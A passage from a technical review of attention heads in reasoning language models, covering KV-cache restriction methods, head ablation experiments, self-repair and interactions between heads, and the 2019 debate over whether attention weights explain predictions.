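After training, the KV groups with the highest gates keep the full cache. The rest keep only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500 as the share of restricted groups rises, with groups chosen by RLKV or by DuoAttention:

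| Model and method | None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-R1, RLKV | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-R1, DuoAttention | 83.0 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 69.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-R1, RLKV | 87.8 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 71.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-R1, DuoAttention | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.2 | 56.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, RLKV | 77.6 | 77.8 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, DuoAttention | 77.6 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 53.8 | 23.6 |

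Du and colleagues report that accuracy on eight benchmarks barely changed with 20 to 60 per cent less cache, depending on the model and task. The cache could be cut less on harder problems. On AIME-24, the Llama model solved 11 of 30 problems with full attention, 12 with 40 per cent of KV groups restricted, 6 with 60 per cent and none with 80 per cent. Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 tolerated less restriction than the other two models, and Du and colleagues think this is because it has seven query heads in each KV group rather than four.

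Qwen-3-4B-Thinking's rise from 77.6 to 83.2 is weak evidence that restricting heads improves reasoning. The model had to finish within 8,192 tokens, so the restriction could raise the score merely by shortening some traces.

The gates also worked on texts much longer than the training texts. On LongReason, a set of reasoning problems with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the Llama model scored 49.3 per cent with full attention. With 60 per cent of groups restricted, it scored 45.3 per cent using RLKV and 35.3 per cent using DuoAttention.

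### Needing the whole trace, or just a longer window?

The collapse at 80 per cent depends heavily on how much recent text the restricted heads keep. Du and colleagues varied this for the Llama model, using different software from that behind the first table. Full attention scored 80.8 per cent:

| Tokens kept by restricted heads | 40% restricted | 60% restricted | 80% restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
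| First 16 and latest 64 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| First 32 and latest 128 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 55.6 |
| First 64 and latest 256 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 64.6 |

With the smallest window, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 40.6. Giving each restricted head another 240 tokens recovered 24 of the 40 lost points, which means that much of the drop came from losing text only a few sentences back. Sentences in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged about 29 tokens, and at that length 64 tokens cover little more than two sentences.

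A mismatch between training and testing probably made the collapse worse. During training, restricted heads could see the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. A head that often needs text from 150 tokens back would have lost nothing when its gate fell, but it could not see that text in the test with the smallest window. Training the gates with the test window would show how much the mismatch matters.

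### What goes wrong when each kind of head is restricted

Du and colleagues also reversed the procedure, restricting the heads with the highest gates first. In Llama-3.1-8B-R1 and Qwen-2.5-7B-R1, accuracy fell much more sharply when they restricted reasoning-critical heads than when they restricted DuoAttention's retrieval heads or random ones. In Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, reasoning-critical heads and retrieval heads mattered about equally. With 60 per cent of groups restricted, that model still scored higher when it kept its reasoning-critical heads than when it kept its retrieval heads, but with 80 per cent restricted it scored lower. The evidence for a distinct set of reasoning-critical heads therefore comes mainly from two models, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

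The errors also differed. On problems the models solved with full attention, restricting retrieval heads mostly produced fluent traces that ran out of space before reaching an answer, while restricting reasoning-critical heads mostly produced endless repetition or wrong answers. In one case, a model looking for a four-digit number began repeating the factors of 1,111 after about 2,000 tokens. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was again an exception on two benchmarks with 80 per cent of groups restricted.

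The difference in errors is consistent with the two kinds of head having different functions. It could also arise because restricting the reasoning-critical heads did more damage overall, and a badly damaged model may be more likely to repeat itself. Comparing restrictions that lower accuracy by the same amount would distinguish between these explanations.

### The question or the trace?

A restricted head loses access to the question as well as the earlier trace. In the mathematics prompt that Du and colleagues used, about 70 tokens of instructions come before the question, so a head that keeps the first 64 tokens can't attend to the question once the question has left the recent window. The first 128 tokens, which were kept in training, included part of the question. Some heads that seem to need the whole trace may only need the problem statement.

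The effect could be large, judging by Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*. They limited every KV group to 1,024 stored tokens plus a small buffer of recent ones, about a quarter of a typical trace, and compared ways of choosing which tokens to keep. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500:

| Tokens kept | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.9 | 92.2 |
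| Latest only | 24.6 | 66.5 |
| Prompt and latest | 84.3 | 88.4 |
| Random | 45.9 | 75.9 |
| Prompt and random | 87.4 | 91.0 |

Always keeping the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 60 points when the other tokens kept were the most recent ones. With the prompt kept, both models did fairly well even though no head had the whole trace. Wang and colleagues explain that a reasoning model keeps restating the results it is still using, so a random sample of tokens usually contains a copy. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points when every head kept the same random tokens instead of its own sample. But random selection failed completely when the model needed a passcode that had appeared only once, much earlier.

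They also tested how many heads must keep a fact for the model to recall it. They inserted a statement such as "Let zq = 4729" into real traces from Qwen3-4B, which has eight KV groups per layer, and controlled which groups kept it. The model recalled the fact in 3 per cent of trials when only the best group kept it, 60 per cent with two groups, 83 per cent with three and 99 per cent with all eight. They appear to treat same-numbered groups across all layers as one unit, so "one group" probably means an eighth of the model's groups.

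Whether a head looks critical therefore depends on what the other heads can access. If only the best two groups can access the fact, restricting either one cuts recall from 60 per cent to 3 per cent or less. If all eight can, restricting one probably makes little difference. This may partly explain why RLKV's accuracy held up for so long and then collapsed. Retraining the gates with the question available to every head would show which heads depend on the trace itself.

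### A reasoning model with 15 per cent of its heads unrestricted

*Full Attention Strikes Back* reports that a much smaller share of heads needs the full cache. To find them, the researchers put the same passage at the start and end of a long document and measured how much each head attended from the later copy to the earlier one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think, a reasoning model, a small minority of heads scored highly, nearly all of them in the second half of the layers. The Coder model had a similar layout.

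The method, RTPurbo, leaves 15 per cent of query heads with the full cache and limits the others to the first 4 tokens and the latest 8,192. The heads with the full cache also read only some of its tokens, enough to cover an estimated 90 per cent of their attention. The reasoning model solved 26 of 30 problems on each of AIME-24 and AIME-25, the same as with full attention. Its traces could run to 32,000 tokens, so in the longest ones most heads could not attend to the question or most of the earlier reasoning.

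The shares from the three methods can't be compared directly:

| Method | Tokens kept by restricted heads | Share left unrestricted with little loss | Further training of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoAttention | First 64, latest 256 | 25% of heads or 50% of KV groups | None |
| RLKV | First 16, latest 64 | 40–80% of KV groups | None |
| RTPurbo | First 4, latest 8,192 | 15% of query heads | About 600 steps |

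RTPurbo's restricted heads keep about 100 times as many tokens as RLKV's. RTPurbo also trains the model to match its original predictions under the restrictions, so some heads may have taken over functions from others. Lowering the share of unrestricted heads from 15 to 10 per cent reduced accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro from 88.2 to 79.3, while raising it to 30 per cent left accuracy unchanged.

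Retrieval heads themselves differ enormously in how many tokens they use. *Full Attention Strikes Back* gives the number of tokens that three of them needed to cover 90 per cent of their attention, for texts of different lengths:

| Head | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |

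At 64,000 tokens, one head needed more than 1,000 times as many tokens as another. *ReasonAlloc* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Some heads needed nearly 500 tokens to cover a set share of their attention, while others in the same layer needed fewer than 50. A head that needs few tokens isn't necessarily local. The few that head 31 of layer 43 needs can be anywhere in the text.

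How much a head relies on distant text also changes from one step to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Wu and colleagues' copying test to every generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads passed at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 passed at least once. Of the heads that passed at either of two consecutive steps, only about 28 per cent passed at both. *Full Attention Strikes Back* describes head behaviour as highly stable, but it averages over a whole passage, which can hide occasional lookups. With a fixed gate, a head that retrieves only occasionally keeps the full cache either all the time or not at all.

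### How heads can share tokens but need different amounts of history

These results seem to conflict with the overlap that Yang and colleagues found. If all heads in a layer favour the same tokens, including many older ones, why can half of the heads lose nearly all the older text?

The likely answer is that overlap compares ranks, while restriction depends on weights. Consider two heads 20,000 tokens into a trace that rank every token in the same order, with the sink and the latest 1,024 tokens at the top:

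| | Local head | Far-reaching head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the sink and latest 1,024 tokens | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Weight on all older tokens | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Overlap of their top 4,096 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| Change in result when restricted | 0.01 × (o_mid − o_near) | 0.60 × (o_mid − o_near) |

The local head's top-k set includes about 3,000 older tokens only because the set must contain k tokens. If the values differ by the same amount in both heads, restriction changes the far-reaching head's output 60 times as much as the local head's.

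This would let LessIsMore and RLKV both work in the same model. LessIsMore gives local heads a set of older tokens and RLKV takes those tokens away, but neither does much harm because local heads hardly use them. The far-reaching heads must still get the tokens they need, and one shared set can serve them all if the same tokens matter to all of them.

This explanation is inferred from separate experiments. Yang and colleagues measured overlap and Du and colleagues measured the effect of restriction, but neither measured both in the same heads. A direct test would measure both for each head of one reasoning model with trained gates during long traces. For overlap, it would compare heads' top choices among older tokens, excluding the sink and the recent window. For the effect of restriction, it would measure the size of D (o_mid − o_near) after the output matrix. If the explanation is right,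 the outputs of heads with low gates should change little, even when their top older tokens match those of other heads. If their outputs change a lot, redundancy is the better explanation, because other heads must be making up for the loss.

The score that Lin and colleagues use for questions that require several facts comes close to what this test needs. It excludes the sink and recent tokens, then divides the attention on the relevant facts by all the remaining attention. But this division hides how much of a head's total attention goes to those facts. A head that gives only 0.01 of its weight to older text would get the top score of 1 if all of that weight fell on the relevant facts. The test should use the undivided weight instead, and look at each head's largest changes as well as its average, because the average alone would hide rare lookups.

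## What happens when heads are removed?

RLKV cuts off some heads' access to distant text but leaves those heads working. Ablation removes a head's entire contribution, so it tests whether the model needs the head at all. The result depends on what replaces the head's output and which other heads remain.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Park and colleagues split what a head writes at a position into an average over many texts, μ, and a deviation that depends on the current text, x:

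output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, which removes both its average, μ, and its deviation from that average. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, which removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other text, μ + δ(x′), which keeps the average but substitutes the other text's deviation.

Suppose that the output is a single number with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared change is then

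Zero: 10² + 1² = 101

Mean: 1² = 1

Resample: 1² + 1² = 2

Later layers have learned to work with a value near 10, so zeroing the head can do a lot of damage even if the head carries almost no information about the text. Heads that mostly attend to a sink are an example, because they add nearly the same vector at every step.

Mean ablation avoids this problem but has others. If a head writes 5 after a digit and −5 after anything else, equally often, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. Choosing what to average over is also hard in a long trace, since position 3,000 may fall in a calculation in one trace and in an expression of doubt in another. Resampling always supplies a real output, but it can insert false information. If the other trace was about the number 36, the model may go wrong because the 36 was inserted, not because it needed the head. If the head produces the same output in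 both traces, resampling changes nothing.

Park and colleagues tried mean ablation on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing five supposed reasoning heads lowered its score on AMC problems from about 60 to about 50 per cent, and removing five heads from the base model's circuit did the same. They judged mean ablation too weak to distinguish the two groups and used zero ablation instead. This is a questionable reason for changing the method, because two groups whose removal does equal damage may be equally important. However, they treat the zero-ablation results only as evidence that a model needs the heads under complete removal.

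The size of the effect can depend considerably on how heads are removed. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied heads that help small Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how much of the variation in human judgements of meaning was explained by the model's vectors. In the 14-million-parameter model, setting the target heads' query and key matrices to zero lowered this share by 0.03 more than zeroing those of control heads. When the matrices were instead reset to their values after one training step, the difference was 0.05. Neither intervention removes a head's output entirely. A head with zeroed query and key matrices can't weight tokens by content, but it still outputs a mixture of their value vectors.

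### How many heads can a model lose?

Two papers from 2019 started the debate over how many heads a model needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig found that they could often remove many of a model's heads, and in some layers all but one, with little loss of accuracy. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues found heads with recognisable roles, such as tracking position, syntax or rare words, and could safely remove most of the others. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) argues that early pruning methods evaluated each head in isolation and could not account for overlap between heads.

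The effect of removing heads depends as much on which heads are removed as on how many. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing heads that looked redundant on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, left GPT-2-XL's score unchanged or slightly better. Removing random heads cut its accuracy from 61 to 20 per cent. However, without the heads that looked redundant, the models reproduced far fewer memorised passages from their training data, so those heads were redundant only for LAMBADA. Removing different sets of heads had this effect, which suggests that memorisation is spread over many heads.

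Even on ordinary benchmarks, the effect of removing heads depends on the measure. Sok and colleagues compared their sink-based pruning of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda-SP, a method that ranks components by their weights and activations. With a quarter pruned, the sink-based version answered more multiple-choice questions correctly (63.1 per cent against 57.2) but predicted ordinary text less well, with almost twice the perplexity (20.6 against 10.8).

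Models with fewer heads seem to depend more on each one. Sok and colleagues removed single heads from three models. Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads while the others have more than 1,000, was the most sensitive to losing heads with weak sinks. Rivière and Trott's ablations did about 30 times as much damage in their smaller model as in a larger one with 16 times as many heads. In the larger model, the damage appeared mainly in the first half of the layers and was gone by the last one, so the final layers apparently did not need what the ablated heads supplied.

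Accuracy can drop sharply after pruning even when the task doesn't require the removed heads. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) trained models with 32 heads to judge whether film reviews were positive. Pruning them to 10 heads cut accuracy from 82.0 to 71.7 per cent, but further training brought it back to 81.5, and models that had only 10 heads from the start reached 82.1. Ten heads were therefore enough for the task, but the larger models had spread the work across all 32. These results come from tiny classifiers, and the paper warns that multi-step reasoning may need more heads.

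### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model needs its receiver heads, which concentrate their long-range attention on a few sentences. They used 32 competition problems that the intact 14-billion-parameter model solved between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and ran the model 16 times on each. They removed the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis out of 1,920. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of other heads from the same layers. Receiver heads are concentrated in late layers, so without this matching the test might only measure how much the model needs those layers.

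Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the larger ablations, with the margin of the 95 per cent confidence interval after the ± sign:

| Kind of head | None removed | 256 removed | 512 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | 64.1 ± 8.1 | 48.8 ± 9.5 | 27.7 ± 10.5 |
| Matched controls | 64.1 ± 8.1 | 52.7 ± 9.8 | 37.3 ± 9.8 |

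Accuracy was 9.6 points lower after removing 512 receiver heads than after removing 512 control heads (p = 0.02). The difference remained significant when Bogdan and colleagues excluded answers that exceeded the 16,384-token limit. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because more than half of the heads in some late layers counted as receiver heads, so the control set had to include some of them too.

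This is moderate evidence that receiver heads matter more than others, but the difference is small compared with the total loss. Removing receiver heads lowered the score by 36.4 points, while removing control heads from the same layers lowered it by 26.8, about three quarters as much. A set of 512 is also more than a quarter of the model's heads. Removing only the top 16, on which Bogdan and colleagues based most of their analysis of sentences, might make no measurable difference.

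Removing the 256 heads with the highest kurtosis lowered the score by 15.3 points, and removing the next 256 lowered it by another 21.1. If kurtosis were a good guide to importance, the first drop should have been the larger one. The confidence intervals are wide, but the controls show the same acceleration, with drops of 11.4 and then 15.4 points. This suggests that the damage depends less on which heads are removed than on how many remain to compensate.

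### Heads that appear during training

Park and colleagues instead removed only about five to ten heads at a time, chosen using the circuit comparison described earlier. A circuit's nodes are attention heads, feed-forward networks, the input and the output, and each connection carries one component's output to a later component.

To find the important connections, Park and colleagues ran the model on two prompts, one with each style of opening, and scored the connection from component u to component v as

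score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (average gradient at v's input)

The gradient measures how strongly a small change at v's input would affect the model's prediction. The method averages it over a series of steps between the two prompts, because a single gradient can be misleading. Suppose u's output rises by 2 from one prompt to the other, and the gradients at three steps between them are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The average gradient is 0.2, so the score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Using only the last gradient would give a score of zero, wrongly suggesting that the connection doesn't matter. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 connections with the highest scores and then filtered out weak ones.

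A head is called emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. On AIME-24, the circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B contained 56 heads. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had 32 emergent heads. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, produced 34, and GRPO produced 19 or 20, depending on the training problems.

The new heads also appeared differently under SFT and GRPO. Park and colleagues rebuilt the circuit every 100 training steps. Under SFT, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most of them stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the model's reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training tries out heads and keeps those that lead to reward.

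At least some of this has simpler explanations. A head counts as part of a circuit only if its score passes a cut-off, so a slight rise in score can make a head "emergent", and a head near the cut-off can enter and leave the circuit repeatedly without changing much. SFT also used a learning rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run, so it may have changed more heads because it changed the whole model more. The contrast between SFT and GRPO was less clear in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO added many heads after step 500 and the result looked closer to SFT.

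More heads in the circuit did not mean better reasoning. After SFT, the 1.5-billion-parameter model newly failed more problems than it newly solved. On one AIME problem about complex numbers, it correctly reached 540 but kept checking and never gave a final answer, whereas the base model had answered correctly.

### Switching reasoning off

Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can either write a reasoning trace or answer directly. Park and colleagues found no heads that appeared only in the thinking-mode circuit, although such heads should exist if reasoning relied on a special set. The circuit for direct answers contained many more heads, and the researchers suggest that the additional heads compensate for the missing trace.

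They then removed some of the extra heads, or halved their output, while the model answered directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Thinking on | Thinking off | Off, heads removed | Off, heads halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| AIME-25 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| AMC | 89.1 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 56.6 |
| GPQA | 63.1 | 44.9 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
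| MATH | 93.8 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 81.8 |

Removing the heads raised four of the five scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they compensate for anything. Park and colleagues reply that the extra heads help the model explore different solutions. With up to 64 attempts at each AIME-24 problem, the intact model solved slightly more than the altered versions.

The gains on AIME are also small, at two problems out of 30 in each year. If the heads only hurt performance, halving their output should bring part of the same gain, but on AIME-24 the model solved three fewer problems. Chance could explain both the gains and this loss. The difference between thinking and not thinking is far larger than any effect of removing heads, so it seems to come from the written trace and not from a separate set of heads.

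### Removing the new heads

Park and colleagues also removed heads from models with and without reasoning training. "Base heads" in the table are those found only in the base model's circuit, and "trivia heads" come from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. All scores are percentages:

| Heads removed | Distilled 1.5B, AIME-24 | Distilled 1.5B, AMC | Distilled 7B, AIME-24 | Distilled 7B, AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC |
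|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 | 38.5 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 | 35.6 |
| Base heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 | 34.2 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 | 3.4 |

The fall from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME-24 amounts to one problem. On AIME-25, the same model solved three fewer problems without its reasoning heads and one fewer without its base heads, which fits the theory better. But the base heads mattered more on AMC and GPQA. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME-24 score by four problems. Removing either of the other two groups also raised it by three or four, so the most likely explanation is that the intact model had an unlucky run.

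Removing the trivia heads did by far the most damage in the small models, and every score of the distilled model fell to zero. A model that solves nothing has probably lost a basic ability, such as writing coherent text. The collapse therefore shows that the heads are essential, but it is very little evidence of what the model needs them for.

The paper's most dramatic result came from removing the mid-to-late-layer heads that emerged under SFT, which reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's scores on AIME-24, AMC and MATH almost to zero. The intact scores (13.3, 38.5 and 56.0) are those of the base model, before SFT. If the ablation was done on that model, the heads were already indispensable before the training that supposedly created their role. Removing other reasoning heads from the same model did much less damage, lowering the AMC score by only three points.

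Changing the strength of heads is a further check, because strengthening a head that helps with a task should improve performance and weakening it should reduce performance. Park and colleagues tried both halving the output of the heads that emerged early in GRPO training on word problems and multiplying it by 1.3. AIME-24 accuracy fell to 3.3 per cent under both changes, while MATH scores rose under both. Only the AMC score moved in opposite directions, rising to 42.1 with weaker heads and falling to 30.1 with stronger ones, so the heads seem to hinder performance on that test.

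Bogdan and colleagues removed random heads from the same layers as a comparison, but none of these tests did. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of any loss is specific to the chosen heads.

### Heads ranked by what they do together

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, ranked heads by how their activity relates to that of other heads. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token as a model solved GSM8K word problems. For each pair of heads, they asked what the two lengths at one token reveal about the lengths at the next. Some of this information is available from either head alone, and the rest only from both together, just as you need to see two coin tosses to know whether they match.

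The researchers call heads with mostly joint information "composition-oriented" and heads with mostly shared information "preservation-oriented". They removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT cumulatively, in order of rank. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when composition-oriented heads were removed first, more slowly with random heads, and slowest with preservation-oriented heads. They report the same trend in four other models.

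We would expect this if heads with shared information can stand in for one another. But composition-oriented heads are concentrated in middle layers, while the random heads came from nearly the whole model, so the curves may partly show that middle layers matter more. Output length is also a crude summary, since two heads can write vectors of equal length with entirely different content.

A much simpler task gave a clearer result. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had Llama3-70B continue patterns of arbitrary words of the form ABA or ABB. They identified three groups of heads by patching outputs between prompts. In their account, one group turns words into abstract symbols, a second predicts the next symbol, and a third finds the word that symbol stands for. When they removed heads from any of these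 groups in order of importance, the probability of the correct word quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost the entire model.

Here a limited set of heads is clearly necessary. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because it compares the most important heads in each layer with the least important ones, not with random ones. The test also used only 20 prompts. More importantly, the model had to produce one word, so it had no chance to correct a mistake. A reasoning model without those heads could have thousands of tokens in which to do so.

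### Self-repair and backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced how a small GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few late heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little before, which the paper calls backup heads, began to copy the name instead. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate.

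Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the score of the right answer with how much that score falls when the head is removed. For example, if a head directly adds 2.0 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the remaining components have made up 1.5, or 75 per cent of the loss. An experimenter who looked only at the fall in the score would underestimate what the head does in the intact model.

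Some of this repair happens without a backup head, because models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before computing the output. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the first number measures support for the right answer. Rescaling to length 1 makes that number 0.6. If removing a head leaves (3, 8), the length falls to 8.54 and the rescaled number is 0.35. Dividing by the original length of 10 would have given 0.30, so rescaling alone restores about a sixth of the loss.

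While a model processes a single token, only later layers can respond to a missing head, because heads in the same layer don't read each other's output. In a reasoning trace, however, once the model has written a token under ablation, every layer can respond to that token at later positions, including layers before the missing head. For example, a model that has made an arithmetic slip can check its work and find the error.

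Bogdan and colleagues suggest that this is why they had to remove so many heads before accuracy fell, but they did not test the idea. One test would be to remove the heads while the model reads a trace that the intact model wrote, and measure how much its next-token predictions change. If removing 128 heads changes these predictions a lot but leaves final accuracy unchanged, the model recovers through the text it writes. If the predictions hardly change, either other components must be compensating within each step or the heads contributed little.

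### Interactions between heads

Take an invented model in which removing head A costs 1 point of accuracy, removing head B costs 2, and removing both costs 24. If the heads had independent effects, the joint loss would be 3. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 24 − 1 − 2 = 21 points

Testing each head alone would miss these 21 points and make both heads look expendable. Adding up the losses from single ablations can also count the same loss twice. If A prepares information that only B uses, removing either head might lower the score by 20 points, and removing both might also lower it by 20. The interaction is then 20 − 20 − 20 = −20. Induction heads are an example, because they depend on a head in an earlier layer.

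Removing two heads can show a large interaction even if neither takes over from the other. For example, if heads A and B each add 1 to the right answer's score, and that answer leads its nearest rival by 1.5, removing only one of them leaves it ahead by 0.5. Removing both leaves it behind by 0.5, and the model gets the problem wrong. Accuracy falls only when both heads are removed, even though neither responds to the loss of the other. Measuring the change in scores as well as accuracy would distinguish this case from self-repair.

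Testing every pair of heads is impractical. A model with 1,920 heads has 1,842,240 pairs, and using 512 traces for each pair, as Bogdan and colleagues did for each condition, would require more than 900 million traces. Even testing every pair may not be enough, because a function with three backups is lost only when the original head and all three backups are removed.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid this by adjusting all heads at once. They give each head a gate between 0 and 1 and train the gates to make the correct text more likely, leaving the model itself unchanged. They train the gates twice, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open even under pressure to close, "interfering" if its gate closes even under pressure to open, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the pressure.

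In Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, 53 per cent of heads were facilitating for mathematics, compared with 26 per cent for syntax and 27 per cent for common-sense questions. But the same heads did not come out as facilitating every time. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, and for Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
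|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. As with RLKV's gates, the pressure to close may leave only one of two interchangeable heads open, and chance may decide which. If both are equally likely to stay open, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being kept in all ten runs, but a 99.9 per cent chance of being kept in at least one. Imperfect training of the gates could also cause some of the variation.

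Heads are only partly interchangeable. Mathematics has the largest share of heads that were needed in every run, and about a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B seem to do something for mathematics that the others could not replace. In these tests, the models predicted existing worked solutions and had no chance to correct themselves, so a model writing its own trace might not need some of these heads.

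Heads are therefore not causally independent in general, since what one contributes often depends on which others remain. For long reasoning traces the evidence is thinner, but Bogdan and colleagues came within one measurement of a direct test. They removed the top 256 receiver heads and the top 512, but not the heads ranked 257 to 512 on their own. If those alone cost as much as the 256 controls did, the interaction between the two halves would be

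36.4 − 15.3 − 11.4 = 9.7 points

That would be about a quarter of the total loss. It would mean that each half of the receiver heads partly compensates for the loss of the other, or that the model can tolerate a moderate loss but not a large one. A small interaction would instead suggest that the heads contribute separately, with each contribution too small to detect when only a few heads are missing.

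## What can attention weights not show?

One extra pass through the model gives the attention weights of every head, whereas ablation takes hundreds of traces for each set of heads. Judging a token's importance from its weight alone therefore takes much less computation. Researchers were already arguing about whether this is valid before reasoning models existed, partly because they meant different things by "explanation".

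### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small networks for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. An encoder reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Researchers often highlighted the words with the highest weights as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace asked whether this explanation was faithful, meaning that it shows why the model made its prediction.

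They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the word's gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the word would affect the prediction. The other was how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted. On IMDb film reviews, attention and gradients had a rank correlation of 0.37, so they ranked about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On a task that sorted messages about hockey from messages about baseball, the correlation was only about 0.1.

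"Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". A search found very different weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model still gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was a task that identified diabetes from hospital records. When a patient had the disease, a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

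Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing. But they objected to the altered weights because the search had picked them separately for each text, and the model's own attention layer might never produce them. They proposed four other tests.

One test set all attention weights equal, which barely changed performance on some tasks. On news articles, for example, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does not need its attention layer, altering the weights can't reveal much about whether attention explains predictions. In another test, the same model was trained from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary anyway. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

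In the third test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The fourth test supplied one set of these weights. It trained an "adversary", a complete model that had to imitate the original's predictions on every text while attending as differently as possible. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores:

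| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights guided the simpler model better than the weights it learned for itself, so they contained information about which words mattered. The adversary's weights were usually much worse guides. Still, an adversary could match the original's accuracy on film reviews with clearly different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. They distinguish this from a plausible explanation, which only has to be a reasonable account of a decision, so a second set of weights does not refute it.

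The two papers are therefore less opposed than their titles suggest. Attention weights can provide information about a text without being the reason for a prediction. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, later studied whether attention maps help people trust and rely on a model appropriately. They used only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that attention does not work as an explanation.

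### Why weight and influence come apart

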